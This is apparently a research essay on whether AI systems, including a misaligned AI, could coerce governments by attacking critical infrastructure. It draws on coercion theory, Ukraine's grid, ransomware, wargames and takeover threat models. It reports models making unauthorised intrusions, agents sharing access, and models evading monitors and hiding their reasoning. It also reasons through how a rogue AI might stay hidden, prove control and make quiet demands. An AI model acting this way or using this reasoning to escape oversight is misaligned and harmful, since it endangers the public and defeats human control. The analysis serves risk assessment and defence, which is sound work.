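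The conditions were also unusual, because testers had told the models to attack something and had removed safeguards that normally accompany public versions. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. But the problem is not clearly solved in newer models, and how well a model appears to behave evidently depends on the test. In OpenAI's tests, Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than its predecessor did. AISI, however, found in September that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

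### Several agents and one controller

No published incident shows several AI agents acting together, on their own initiative, against infrastructure. The closest thing to such cooperation happened in AISI's tests, where one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge and explaining how to use accounts it had created. Later agents found and used the accounts.

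The agents' coordination was basic. They had the same task and passed on some access, but they did not divide up targets or agree on when to act. Because they coordinated, the ten AISI runs do not count as ten independent decisions to misbehave. Sperisen and colleagues observed a simpler case, in which one AI model used progress that a different model had already made on a target.

People have already used AI to attack many targets at once. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's programming agent against about thirty organisations around the world. According to Just Security, the agent did 80% to 90% of the work, while people directed the campaign. This is the clearest evidence that AI can reduce the labour one controller needs, but it doesn't show whether the agent would have chosen such a campaign itself, or whether all thirty organisations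 could have been disabled on the same day.

Other human attackers use AI mainly to write their tools. Help Net Security lists several groups whose software showed signs of being written by AI in the second quarter of 2026, including one that attacked Russian defence companies. Many attacks still need little skill, as the campaign against small American water systems showed that summer. The heads of the US, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand cybersecurity agencies have jointly called for better basic security, which AISI says matters more as AI advances.

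Developers can restrict their own models, but similar abilities soon appear in models that anyone can run. AISI found that two open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A company can't monitor or shut down copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers.

### Secrecy and the chance of being stopped

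Classification rules slow down a government's hackers, but an AI acting on its own would not need to follow them. It would still have to hide its activity from developers and defenders, especially if it had to keep many intrusions hidden until the last one was ready. In Irregular's tests, Astra succeeded at 52% of attempts on evasion tasks, almost the same as its predecessor's 51%, even though its other skills had improved.

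Organisations have a mixed record of noticing unauthorised activity by AI systems. When Anthropic contacted two of the companies whose systems its models had entered, neither had detected the activity. Anthropic took until August to find an incident from January. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and stopped all the runs within an hour, but the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier.

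OpenAI later paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August 2026 while it strengthened its test environments and monitoring. Its largest planned training run remained on hold while it used smaller runs to assess the models' behaviour and check its safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

Under rules introduced in August, automated monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff must then pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm (Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026)). Anthropic's incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours per run, so a delay of an hour would still have left time to interrupt most of the work.

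The rules only help if the monitor detects the problem. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents. However, one type of monitor, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated. OpenAI reports that Astra reveals less incriminating information in its reasoning than its predecessor did, and can sometimes evade internal monitors when testers instruct it to. A misaligned AI might try to evade them without being instructed.

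### What AI does for defenders

The skills that let a model attack a system also help the system's owners repair it. During a two-week exercise, AISI used frontier models to search a test version of its own research platform for configuration errors, and fixed several real problems. OpenAI asked Astra to write reports and fixes for the flaws the model had found in the browser and the operating system, and passed the findings to the organisations that maintain the software. The company initially gave only a group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, and planned wider access for defenders later (OpenAI).

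The National Academies expect AI to favour attackers in the near term but possibly defenders over a longer period (*Implications of AI for Cybersecurity*, 2026). Attackers would benefit first because AI can speed up the search for a flaw more easily than the repair. Defenders have to check each alert, coordinate teams and make sure that a change doesn't break anything. The Academies also warn that there is no widely accepted way to measure AI's cyber abilities. AISI is adding active defenders to its simulated networks, which should show more clearly how attackers and defenders compare.

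Infrastructure is likely to benefit later than most other sectors. Sabin points out that many operators are short of staff and money, and that testing or upgrading their equipment can interrupt service. More reports of flaws don't help an organisation that can't deal with the reports it already has. The volunteers behind cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of flaws after receiving too many poor ones written by AI.

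By October 2026, the White House, AI companies and security organisations had begun programmes to give infrastructure operators resources or reduce their costs. These could matter more to small utilities than access to the best model, because a utility with two employees may have nobody to install a patch. Shared suppliers can also help, because one patch to a common product can protect thousands of sites. But a faulty update can disable thousands of sites at once, as the CrowdStrike failure showed, so operators have good reason to test even urgent patches before installing them everywhere.

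## Whether damage to infrastructure makes governments comply

An attack can badly damage a country without making its government give in. Political scientists who study coercion try to explain when such pressure works. In *Coercion Theory*, Biddle (2020) traces the modern study of coercion to *Arms and Influence*, a 1966 book by the economist Thomas Schelling.

### What a threat has to contain

An attacker can take something by brute force or coerce the victim into giving it up. Schelling argues in his chapter "The Diplomacy of Violence" that brute force succeeds when it is used, but that the power to hurt works best "when held in reserve". Past pain affects the victim's decision mainly as a sign of what may come next.

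Coercion therefore works only if the victim knows what the coercer wants, still has something to lose, and believes that refusing will bring harm and complying will prevent it. In another chapter, *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling points out that "One more step and I shoot" works only because it implies "And if you stop I won't."

A simple rule puts these requirements together. Conceding makes sense for the victim only if:

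Cost of conceding < future harm × (chance of harm after refusal − chance of harm after compliance)

Suppose an attacker threatens $100 billion of further damage, and the victim thinks the damage is 90% likely if it refuses. If the victim trusts the attacker enough to believe that complying would lower the chance to 10%, any concession that costs less than $80 billion is worth making. If it trusts the attacker less and believes that complying would lower the chance only to 70%, the limit is $20 billion. Governments consider more than money, but doubting the attacker's promise to hold back still weakens a threat as much as doubting its warning does.

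The rule leaves out damage that has already happened, so an attacker that does all the damage it can on the first day has little left to bargain with. If it destroys transformers, the blackout will last for months whatever the government does, and the destruction can only show what might happen to other targets. An attacker would have more leverage with a system that it can switch off and then allow to come back on. The damage that is hardest to repair is therefore more useful for disabling a government than for bargaining with one.

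### Who can promise that the attacks will end

A single controller can have more leverage than thirty separate attackers who together do the same physical damage, because it can offer to stop all of it. If each of the thirty caused a thirtieth of that $100 billion, meeting one attacker's demands would save at most about $3.3 billion, and news of the payment might attract others.

The attacker's offer to stop the attacks is only as reliable as its control over them. Hired criminals may carry on for their own reasons, and malicious software may keep spreading after its makers want it to stop. The attacker also has to prove that it is in control, for example by suspending all the attacks at an hour it has announced. Otherwise, an unrelated outage could look like a broken promise.

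Whether a government complies also depends on what the coercer demands. Schelling distinguishes deterrence, which means threatening someone to stop them from acting, from what he calls compellence, which means threatening them to make them act. A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, and each day the target holds back and goes unharmed confirms the coercer's implied promise not to harm it if it complies. A compellent threat needs a deadline, a definite statement of how much is demanded, and usually some initial harm. The victim also has to believe that if it retreats one mile, the coercer won't demand a second. Schelling thinks this is hard to show in advance without a long record of keeping one's word.

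Compliance with a compellent demand is also easy to see. A government can hardly withdraw an army or hand over a province unnoticed, whereas it can leave something undone without admitting that it was afraid. The humiliation of conceding publicly gives it another reason to refuse.

### Bombing

The best-known study of whether hurting civilians makes governments concede is Pape's *Bombing to Win* (1996), which examined 33 coercive air campaigns from 1917 to 1991, divided into 40 cases. Pape included only cases with an important demand and a threat that the target understood, and excluded those in which one side had a monopoly of force. He counted a case as a success if the target met the demand before its final defeat.

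Pape's theory treats the value of resisting as:

R = B × p(B) − C × p(C)

A government should concede when the expected cost of holding out exceeds the expected benefit. An attacker can try to force this through "punishment", which raises the expected cost to civilians, or "denial", which lowers the target's chance of winning.

To compare the two, Pape graded how vulnerable the target's civilians and its military strategy were in each case. Civilian vulnerability was "medium" if much of the population had to change its daily life, "high" if at least 1% might die, and "very high" if at least 5% might. Military vulnerability was high if the target's leaders could no longer be sure of holding or taking the disputed territory, even with extra effort. The numbers of successes were:

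| Civilian vulnerability | Military vulnerability high or very high | Military vulnerability medium or lower | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| High or very high | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 16 |
| Medium or lower | 8 of 9 | 0 of 15 | 8 of 24 |
| All cases | 14 of 17 | 2 of 23 | 16 of 40 |

Four of the successes involved nuclear weapons. Without them, coercion succeeded in exactly a third of cases whether or not civilian vulnerability was high, and in none of the 21 cases where the target's military position was still reasonably sound.

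American bombing failed to change North Vietnam's policy from 1965 to 1968, but a similar campaign in 1972 won at least a modest concession. Pape notes in *Hammer and Anvil* (2022) that the later bombing killed fewer civilians, but by then North Vietnam had switched from guerrilla warfare to a conventional invasion, which air power could stop. Pape identifies only one possible success for punishment in a century, Serbia's surrender of Kosovo in 1999, and finds NATO's threat to invade a better explanation.

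Several problems limit how far the table can be generalized. Pape chose the grades for both vulnerability and outcome, and a government with high military vulnerability is close to losing anyway. Other scholars have found the categories too mechanistic, according to War on the Rocks. Several cases also come from the same war. Even so, many of the grades would have to be wrong for the table to be evidence that civilian suffering usually makes governments comply.

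Air forces have favoured electrical systems as targets for decades. Griffith's *Strategic Attack of National Electrical Systems* (1994), by a US Air Force major, identifies four aims for attacking them: lowering civilian morale, putting pressure on leaders, hampering military operations and cutting war production. Griffith found that only cutting war production was a sound reason, and then only in a war of attrition against a self-sufficient country. Otherwise the military benefit was minimal, and the indirect harm to civilians could damage the attacker politically.

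### Ukraine's grid, 2022–2026

Russia's campaign against Ukraine's electricity supply is the longest recent test. It had the main parts of a coercive threat. In November 2022, after weeks of strikes, President Putin's spokesman suggested that Ukraine could end its people's suffering by meeting Russia's demands, according to the Belarusian news site Zerkalo. A single government also controlled the strikes and could have stopped them.

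President Zelenskyy said in June 2024 that Russia had destroyed 9 gigawatts of generating capacity, equal to half of the previous winter's peak demand. Russian attacks left millions of people without electricity and heat in freezing temperatures during the winter of 2025–26, according to a UN-backed inquiry described in ABC News' *Russia committed war crimes in Ukraine by attacking energy grid* (2026). In August 2026, Russia's defence ministry promised more strikes and told Ukrainians that they would freeze in winter, according to h.ua's *Комісія ООН назвала удари Росії по енергетиці України воєнними злочинами* (2026).

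Ukraine's energy ministry counted more than 1,000 strikes on the energy sector between September and late November 2026. ABC News' *Russian attacks on Ukraine's energy grid intensify ahead of winter* (2026) describes an elderly woman in Kyiv who had power for only a few hours a day and lost heat, gas and water whenever it went out. On 4 December, the grid operator extended round-the-clock outages to most regions, and the energy minister said Russia was striking repair crews (Vivdych, *Fix it, get hit again*, 2026). Experts expected a winter power shortage of 2.57 to 6 gigawatts, according to LB.ua's *Росія намагається розєднати енергосистему України а імпорт критично дорожчає* (2026).

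Yet after four years Ukraine was still fighting, partly because it kept repairing the damage. Crews restored power to nearly 15 million customers in November 2026 alone, according to h.ua's *Росія за три дні зими завдала понад 40 ударів по енергетиці України* (2026), though that total may count some customers more than once. Ukraine could also import electricity and equipment. Russia was demanding a lot, since Ukraine's territory and independence were at stake, and Ukraine had little reason to trust Russia after it broke a 1994 pledge to respect Ukraine's borders.

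The share of Ukrainians who rejected any territorial concession did fall, from 82% in May 2022 to 51% in December 2024, according to surveys by the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology. Blackouts may have contributed, but so may heavy casualties, lost territory and doubts about American support, and the surveys can't separate these causes. Concessions may also not have been Russia's main aim by 2026. Oleksandr Danylyuk, an analyst at the British defence institute RUSI, told ABC News that Russia's aim was "cumulative economic damage and urban destabilization".

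The campaign also had negative consequences for Russia. Ukraine attacked Russia's oil refineries and, according to Zelenskyy, disabled more than half of the country's refining capacity. Russia's energy minister listed mobile generators and equipment stockpiles among the preparations for winter (Stanovych's *Russia calls its power grid stable but prepares for plant failures* (2026)). The UN's commission of inquiry concluded that the attacks on Ukraine's energy supply were war crimes and crimes against humanity (United Nations in Ukraine's *Russian authorities committed crimes against humanity through attacks on Ukraine’s energy infrastructure* (2026)).

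### Why cyberattacks have rarely coerced states

Well before AI could carry out cyberattacks, researchers doubted that such attacks were very useful for coercing governments. *The Myth of Cyberwar* (Gartzke, 2013) argues that damage to computers is usually temporary and matters politically only if the attacker can turn it into something lasting, which generally takes conventional force. *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2017) checks cyber operations against the standard requirements of a threat, including clear communication, credibility and reassurance, and concludes that cyber power is a weak tool of coercion by itself but useful alongside other kinds of power.

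*Cyber Strategy* (Valeriano, Jensen and Maness, 2018) coded 192 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2014 and found that about 6% produced a concession. Many of the operations were spying or disruption that came with no demand, so this figure doesn't measure how often cyber threats succeed. The data would also miss any state that quietly gave in to a private threat.

One explanation for the poor record is that attackers must trade off the speed of a cyber operation, the intensity of its effects, and their control over the system and what happens to it. *The Subversive Trilemma* (Maschmeyer, 2021) argues that this trade-off arises because cyber operations, like undercover spies, secretly exploit weaknesses in an opponent's own systems. Attackers who rush have less time to learn how a system behaves, so they usually get weaker effects and less control. A wider attack is harder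 to keep hidden and harder to steer. Maschmeyer tested the theory on five major Russian operations against Ukraine and found that they had limited strategic value.

The trade-off between speed, intensity and control is particularly bad for coercion, because the attacker may have to meet its own deadline, cause enough harm to matter and be able to stop, all at the same time. NotPetya caused great damage, but the attackers had almost no control over it.

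Healey (2022) objected that this assessment ignores several key factors. In reply, Maschmeyer (2022) accepted that cyber operations have many uses but maintained that they become less effective as the attacker's goals become more important and urgent. By this argument, they would be less effective for making a government comply during a crisis, because that goal is both important and urgent.

Another problem is that an attacker who reveals enough to make a threat believable may also reveal enough for the victim to remove it. *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the signalling paradox. As Maschmeyer points out in Lawfare, a missile remains dangerous after its owner displays it, whereas a victim who discovers an intruder can cancel passwords, repair flaws and remove malicious software.

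Bahrami and colleagues nevertheless expect AI to make such attacks more successful. They blame past failures on human limits, such as how many campaigns a team can run and how quickly it can replace an attack method that defenders have blocked. They compare the speed of attack with the speed of recovery. If an attacker disables five sites a day and crews restore three, the number out of service grows by two a day even though every repair works. Such an attacker could also offer to stop, which makes repeated short outages better for bargaining than permanent damage.

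No published incident shows an AI sustaining such a campaign. Extra labour would not by itself make an attack's effects easier to predict, and automation could make a promise to stop attacking less credible. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the American think tank CNAS, warns that fully automated attacks would serve geopolitical aims better but would make it harder for people to de-escalate.

### Why ransomware victims pay

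Ransomware, which locks a victim's data until someone pays, shows that cyber coercion can work. In early 2019, victims paid in 85% of the cases handled by Coveware, a company that responds to such attacks. By late 2024 they paid in about 25%, partly because more of them had usable backups.

A ransomware demand is usually small compared with the loss. Colonial Pipeline paid about $4.4 million while its pipeline was shut. Paying takes hours and needs no public vote, and the victim gives up nothing permanent except money. Gangs often unlock a few files to prove that they can undo the damage, and an established gang has a reason to keep its word, because later victims won't pay if earlier ones got nothing.

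Extortion breaks down when the attacker who is paid cannot guarantee that the threat will end. In 2024, the owner of Change Healthcare, which processes a large share of American medical claims, paid $22 million to a gang that rented its software to other criminals. The gang's leaders kept the money and disappeared. The partner who had carried out the attack apparently still had the stolen data, and a second group then demanded another payment.

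Governments have more reason than companies to refuse ransom demands. A company can treat a ransom as a business expense, but a government that pays invites further attacks and shows its citizens that someone else can give it orders. In April 2022, the Conti gang attacked Costa Rica's public sector. The attack disrupted tax and customs systems for weeks and eventually affected 27 institutions, by the president's count. Conti demanded $10 million and later $20 million, a tiny amount relative to the national budget. Costa Rica declared a state of emergency and did not pay.

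### What carries over to a misaligned AI

A state and an AI differ most clearly in how exposed they are to retaliation. Ukraine could bomb refineries in return, but an AI may have no territory or population to hit, and a government may not know where it is running. Schelling remarks that a threat of pure damage "will not work against an unmanned vehicle", and a government would have roughly the same difficulty threatening software. The cases Pape studied may also be a poor guide to an attacker that cannot be hurt, because he excluded those in which the coercer could do unlimited harm while suffering little itself. But a government that can find the AI's computers can switch them off, so the AI's safety would depend on staying hidden or having many copies.

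Bargaining makes it harder for an AI to stay hidden. It could make demands under a false name, but because others could claim the attacks as their own, it would have to prove that it controlled them, and any proof gives investigators evidence. If the AI had many unconnected ways into different systems, it could give up one to demonstrate its control and keep the rest. But it could lose them all if the discovery of one exposed the others.

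A misaligned AI would also start with no record of keeping promises, and its developers would probably have evidence that it had deceived them about its goals. It could build a reputation as ransomware gangs do, by making small demands and promptly ending attacks when they are met, but this would take time and warn defenders. The AI would have reason to doubt the government's promises too, because officials would have a strong incentive to find it and remove its access once the attacks stopped. Each side might therefore refuse a deal that both preferred to continued attacks.

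The easiest demand for an AI to make would be a deterrent one, in which it promises to do no damage if the government leaves certain computers running. The government would not have to do anything in public, and each day without an attack would make the promise more believable. Demands for money, new hardware or legal authority would be harder because they take time to meet and raise fears of more demands. Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* stresses that the size of the demand affects whether coercion succeeds, and introduces the point with Stalin's demands for Finnish territory in 1939. A government asked to give up control permanently would have little reason to comply, since it would lose most of what compliance was meant to protect.

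### Whether greater harm would change the outcome

The argument that governments would comply starts with the nuclear exceptions. In Pape's coding, all four targets of nuclear coercion conceded, including Japan in August 1945 and the Soviet Union in 1962, so a large enough threat can evidently overcome a government's determination. Ukraine has had years to adapt and help from allies whose own grids, factories and banks still work. An attack that disabled power, telecommunications and payments in many countries at once would remove much of that help. It might also stop armed forces from moving or communicating. That would be denial rather than punishment, and successful coercion has usually relied on denial.

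But infrastructure failures have killed far fewer people than those nuclear threats put at risk. Pape's "very high" grade means at least 5% of the population is at risk, or about 17 million people in the United States. Hurricane Maria and the months of blackout that followed killed about 0.09% of Puerto Rico's population. A longer blackout across a continent could be much deadlier, but Pape found no sign that, below the nuclear level, more civilian suffering produced more concessions. The Soviet Union also knew its opponent, could negotiate with it, and received an American promise not to invade Cuba.

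Striking everything at once uses up harm that the attacker could have threatened to do later, and it may cut the communications that bargaining requires. The effects would also be harder to predict and stop. A government that had already suffered the worst might conclude that it had nothing left to protect by giving in.

The evidence that coercion fails is therefore strongest when the attacker makes a large demand and relies on civilian suffering, and much weaker when the demand is small and officials could meet it quietly. A government might well agree to leave a data centre running for two weeks while it looked for a way to remove the threat, and that might be all the time the AI needed.

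## Exercises and arguments about an attack by a rogue AI

No government is publicly known to have faced an AI that attacked infrastructure for its own ends, so the closest evidence about how officials might respond comes from exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one that RAND ran four times over two months starting in spring 2025, using a scenario called "Robot Insurgency".

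### RAND's "Robot Insurgency"

Participants played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior group that advises the American president in a crisis. In the first turn, a cyberattack had hit autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and control systems for water and power. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. Other countries had suffered similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible.

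In the second turn, a week later, the participants learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories. They did not communicate, and their motives were unknown.

Fifty people took part, in groups of 11 to 14. Seventeen were current or former US officials, including seven senior decision-makers, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. All 11 people in the fourth run had government experience, compared with one of the 12 in the third.

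The main finding was that the best response depended on who was responsible, and that the possible responses were incompatible. If China had launched the attack, participants considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading, which a president could hardly request while mobilising against China.

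Players in the game learned the attack's true source after a week. In reality, attribution can take longer or stay unsettled, as it did after the attacks on American water systems in July 2026. An attacker that only wanted to delay a response could benefit from this uncertainty without doing much lasting damage.

Participants also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of infrastructure and military command systems, isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. The EA Forum essay *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* makes the related point that if defenders could stop a superintelligent AI when it tried to do harm, they would also be protected from people who used such an AI.

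### Doubts about a selective shutdown

In all four runs, participants wanted to shut down machines that the attacker might control, but doubted that the government could do so. They did not know which systems were most at risk or even which ones were in use across the country. Private companies own most of these machines, and some of the manufacturers are abroad. Participants also worried that a remote off switch might not work on a machine the attacker already controlled. Some therefore suggested building physical switches into the machines, but two groups raised concerns about security and civil rights.

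Even with a good test for compromised machines, a government could shut down many healthy machines and still miss some compromised ones. Suppose an attacker controls 10,000 of a country's million connected machines, and a test flags 90% of those and 5% of the healthy ones. Shutting down every flagged machine would disable 9,000 compromised machines and 49,500 healthy ones, and leave the attacker with 1,000. If those healthy machines included pumps and ambulances, the government would cause some of the harm the attacker intended.

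AI companies have an easier task, because they control the computers their models run on. But Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) says that powerful AI systems run on many computers, so switching off one machine would not stop them. Companies are therefore trying several layers of defence that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and cut off their computing resources. OpenAI aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems. That could work well for models on its own servers, but it would not stop copies running elsewhere.

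By the second turn, every group wanted to attack the AI, but nobody was sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. One group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and data networks officials would need to coordinate a response. Two groups discussed what to tell the public. Some participants wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

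### Exercises with European officials and members of Congress

RAND ran related exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials in each. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which criminals use a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded the model's developer. In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, and the government loses most of the control it had through the developer.

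This scenario involved misuse by people, but a misaligned AI would pose some of the same difficulties. The officials had no agreed threshold for when a series of incidents becomes a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing. They also relied on the developer's own account of its model's risks, and restricting the model meant damaging a company their government had promoted. International negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis.

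On 21 July 2026, members of two US House committees played Washington in a game against an AI agent playing Beijing. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, the agent's developers had trained it on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The scenario was a crisis over Taiwan in the summer of 2027. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten areas, such as ports, railways and logistics software, and needed three more tokens than its opponent to win an area.

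The American team spread its defences widely. The agent concentrated its first attack on ports and disrupted them for roughly three to five days, while rail and air transport kept working. In later moves, it attacked areas the Americans had left exposed and switched from stopping systems to corrupting the information people use to make decisions. The agent aimed to delay an American deployment, and a few days could be enough even if the ports recovered fully.

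The token rule also illustrates what a single controller adds. Suppose each side has 30 tokens, and the defender puts three in each of the ten areas. A controller can put six tokens in each of five areas and win all five. If 30 separate attackers each place one token at random, any given area has about a 7% chance of getting six or more, so together they win fewer than one area on average. In this example, the controller gains an advantage by concentrating its effort, separate from any it gains by timing its attacks. But this advantage depends on the rule that a side gets nothing for an area it narrowly loses.

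### The limits of games

Smith and colleagues recommend games for problems where researchers do not yet know which factors matter. A game can show what officials ask first, which choices conflict, and what they wish they had prepared. RAND's players, for example, exposed the conflict over China in unscripted answers.

These exercises do not test whether an AI could carry out the attack, because the designers decide that in advance. Many of RAND's participants thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to the rogue AI, but in their scenario it had already spread everywhere. In the CSIS game, the token rule and the scoring determined how much the agent achieved. CSIS did not measure how long a real port would take to recover, and its account covers only one game. CSIS also has an interest in the method, since it recommends that Congress work with think tanks like itself on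 more games of this kind.

RAND's exercise also could not test coercion, because its AI never made a demand and players only had to decide how to fight back, not whether to give in. The exercise is a weak basis for predicting what a real government would do, since it consisted of four sessions with hardly any preparation and the report doesn't count how many players preferred each option. A useful variant would give officials a small, quiet demand with a deadline.

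### Dubber and Lazar's case for a catastrophic attack

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar argue that an AI could cause a catastrophe without being superintelligent. Their argument has four main steps:

1. States build autonomous cyber agents and design them to attack infrastructure, because threatening it is a relatively cheap way to coerce or deter a stronger opponent.
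2. Competition leads states to deploy these agents before testing them fully, and one escapes human control.
3. The agent spreads copies or parts of itself across many networks, so that it can survive the loss of any one machine.
4. Defenders cannot be sure that they have found every part, so the agent can recover and continue its attacks.

Dubber and Lazar suggest that some states may want a "cyber dead hand", an agent that retaliates automatically if the state's leaders are dead or cut off. Losing control of such an agent would be unusually dangerous, because its makers would have designed it to attack without further orders.

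The first step is plausible because states already seem to keep hidden access to other countries' infrastructure. The 2026 incidents with AI models make the second step more credible than it was when Dubber and Lazar wrote, although those models were not military agents and did not set out to escape human control permanently.

The third step is harder. Dubber and Lazar acknowledge that an AI spread across distant computers would suffer from delays, limited bandwidth and difficulty keeping its parts synchronised. They regard these as engineering problems that well-resourced states could solve within a few years. Until someone does, an AI may have to choose between thinking quickly in a large data centre, which has an identifiable owner, location and power supply, and thinking more slowly on scattered machines, which are harder to find and remove it from.

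They also answer three objections. The first is that autonomous agents are too brittle to work without supervision. They reply that computer networks follow well-specified rules, so an agent there has less to interpret than a robot on a battlefield, and that NotPetya did enormous damage without being able to adapt. The second is that defenders would notice so much data moving between networks. They reply that past thefts of hundreds of gigabytes went undetected for some time. The third is that states could ban such agents. They reply that software spreads far more easily than nuclear material, and they doubt that anyone could verify a ban.

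The first two replies support the claim that an agent could spread and survive, but not the claim that it could control the harm it caused. NotPetya's makers could not control the harm from their malware. An agent might survive on thousands of machines without reaching any equipment whose failure would matter to a government.

Their conclusion is also about catastrophe rather than leverage. They define catastrophic risk by the size of the losses, and the source they use places the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami at the lower end of the scale. The tsunami killed more than 200,000 people but gave nobody power over the governments of the affected countries.

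### Where takeover accounts use infrastructure

Well-known accounts of AI takeover rely less on attacking infrastructure than one might expect. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that an AI with a strong goal of self-preservation might try to end its dependence on people and then prevent them from disabling it. They add that if the AI were weaker than humans, it would be rational for it to hide its goals. In this account, the AI has a reason not to destroy infrastructure, because it needs to control it and keep it running.

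In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), Ngo and colleagues place more emphasis on trust. They consider it a salient possibility that misaligned systems persuade people to deploy them widely and then use those positions to take power. They also discuss AI systems that acquire weapons and use them to extort or attack people. An attack on power or water systems could serve as that kind of weapon, but the AI would then face the usual difficulties of coercion.

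*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which two AI systems announce that they are the new government. More than a few percent of people, but fewer than half, accept this, including employees of a robot manufacturer. A world war follows between those who accept the new government and those who reject it. The AI systems depend on human allies at first, and they avoid destroying the economy that supports them until they have built another run by robots. They then kill the remaining people.

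Some arguments assume that an AI that chose to fight would win. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a game in which human authorities either trust an AI or try to shut it down first, while the AI either cooperates or fights. If the AI fights people who trust it, it takes over. In this model, if the AI expects to do at least as well by fighting as by cooperating, conflict is the only stable outcome. That may be right about incentives, but the payoffs already include a successful takeover, so the model is not evidence that an attack could achieve one.

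A dispute about extinction has a similar gap. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, RAND scientist Michael Vermeer argues that it would not be easy for an AI to kill everyone. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that an AI in control could order some people to kill others, and would have no need to hurry. This is a reasonable answer about what might happen after a takeover, but it doesn't explain how an attack on infrastructure would give an AI that control.

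Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that each step in such a scenario needs its own evidence: the first failure, its spread, the breakdown of safeguards, and the loss of any realistic way to recover. By that standard, the 2026 incidents are evidence for an early step, that models can enter real systems without permission, but provide little evidence for the later ones.

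### The cost of fighting back

The strongest responses to a rogue AI could disable the infrastructure that officials want to protect. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers emergency measures that the United States might take quickly and alone against an AI that had spread around the world. One is setting off nuclear explosions at high altitude, which could badly damage power grids and might provoke a nuclear war. Another is shutting down the Internet, which would disrupt finance, public safety and industrial control systems.

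Such a measure makes sense only if it harms the AI's ability to act more than people's ability to respond. If the AI had working backups, the government might cripple its own power and communications and gain little. This gives the AI some leverage even if it attacks nothing, because a government might prefer to leave it running rather than black out the country to remove it.

The AI's leverage depends on how widely it has spread. Cutting power to one data centre would be expensive for its owner and customers, but a country can cope. An AI that runs in three known buildings is therefore much easier to threaten with a shutdown than one with copies in thousands of companies. Removing the AI would also do more harm if hospitals, banks and grid operators relied on it for their daily work.

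### What an AI needs to keep running

An AI that destroyed its own supplies would soon lose its leverage. As AI Impacts points out, current systems need electricity from an external grid, and people run the power plants. If everyone suddenly died, the AI would probably be doomed too. It would face a milder form of the same problem if people survived but could not get to work.

These needs become urgent at different speeds. A data centre that loses grid power stops at once unless it has backup power, which lasts only as long as its batteries or fuel. Copies of the AI in different places can keep running without a network, but they cannot share new information. Computers and cooling equipment break down over months and years. New chips matter most in the long run. If an AI had 100,000 chips and lost 5% of them each year, it would still have about 60,000 after ten years. So electricity and repairs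 would probably limit an AI in a collapsed economy before the loss of chip factories did.

Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human had died. This would require AI systems and robots that could maintain power plants, mine materials, make chips and build data centres. In early 2026, Cotra thought such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten.

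The journalist Timothy B. Lee is much more sceptical. In a debate with Cotra, published as *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years below 10%. His median forecast was 50 years, and he gave a 10% or 20% chance that it would never happen. He argued that robots still lacked the dexterity of human hands and were too expensive, unreliable and hard to repair.

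The two also disagreed about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee suggested that if all chip industry workers vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with the machines and textbooks intact. Cotra replied that companies have a financial reason to train AI on such work, and that a more intelligent AI could learn by trial and error. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI and robots will take over chip production later than software and chip design, partly because factories take so long to build.

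But an AI that needs leverage only briefly does not need to be fully self-sufficient. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI population takes tens of millions of people, including everyone who supplies it with power and equipment. Running one existing data centre for two weeks takes far fewer people, and they might not know they were helping a misaligned AI. Cotra's estimate becomes relevant again if the AI wants to keep its leverage for years.

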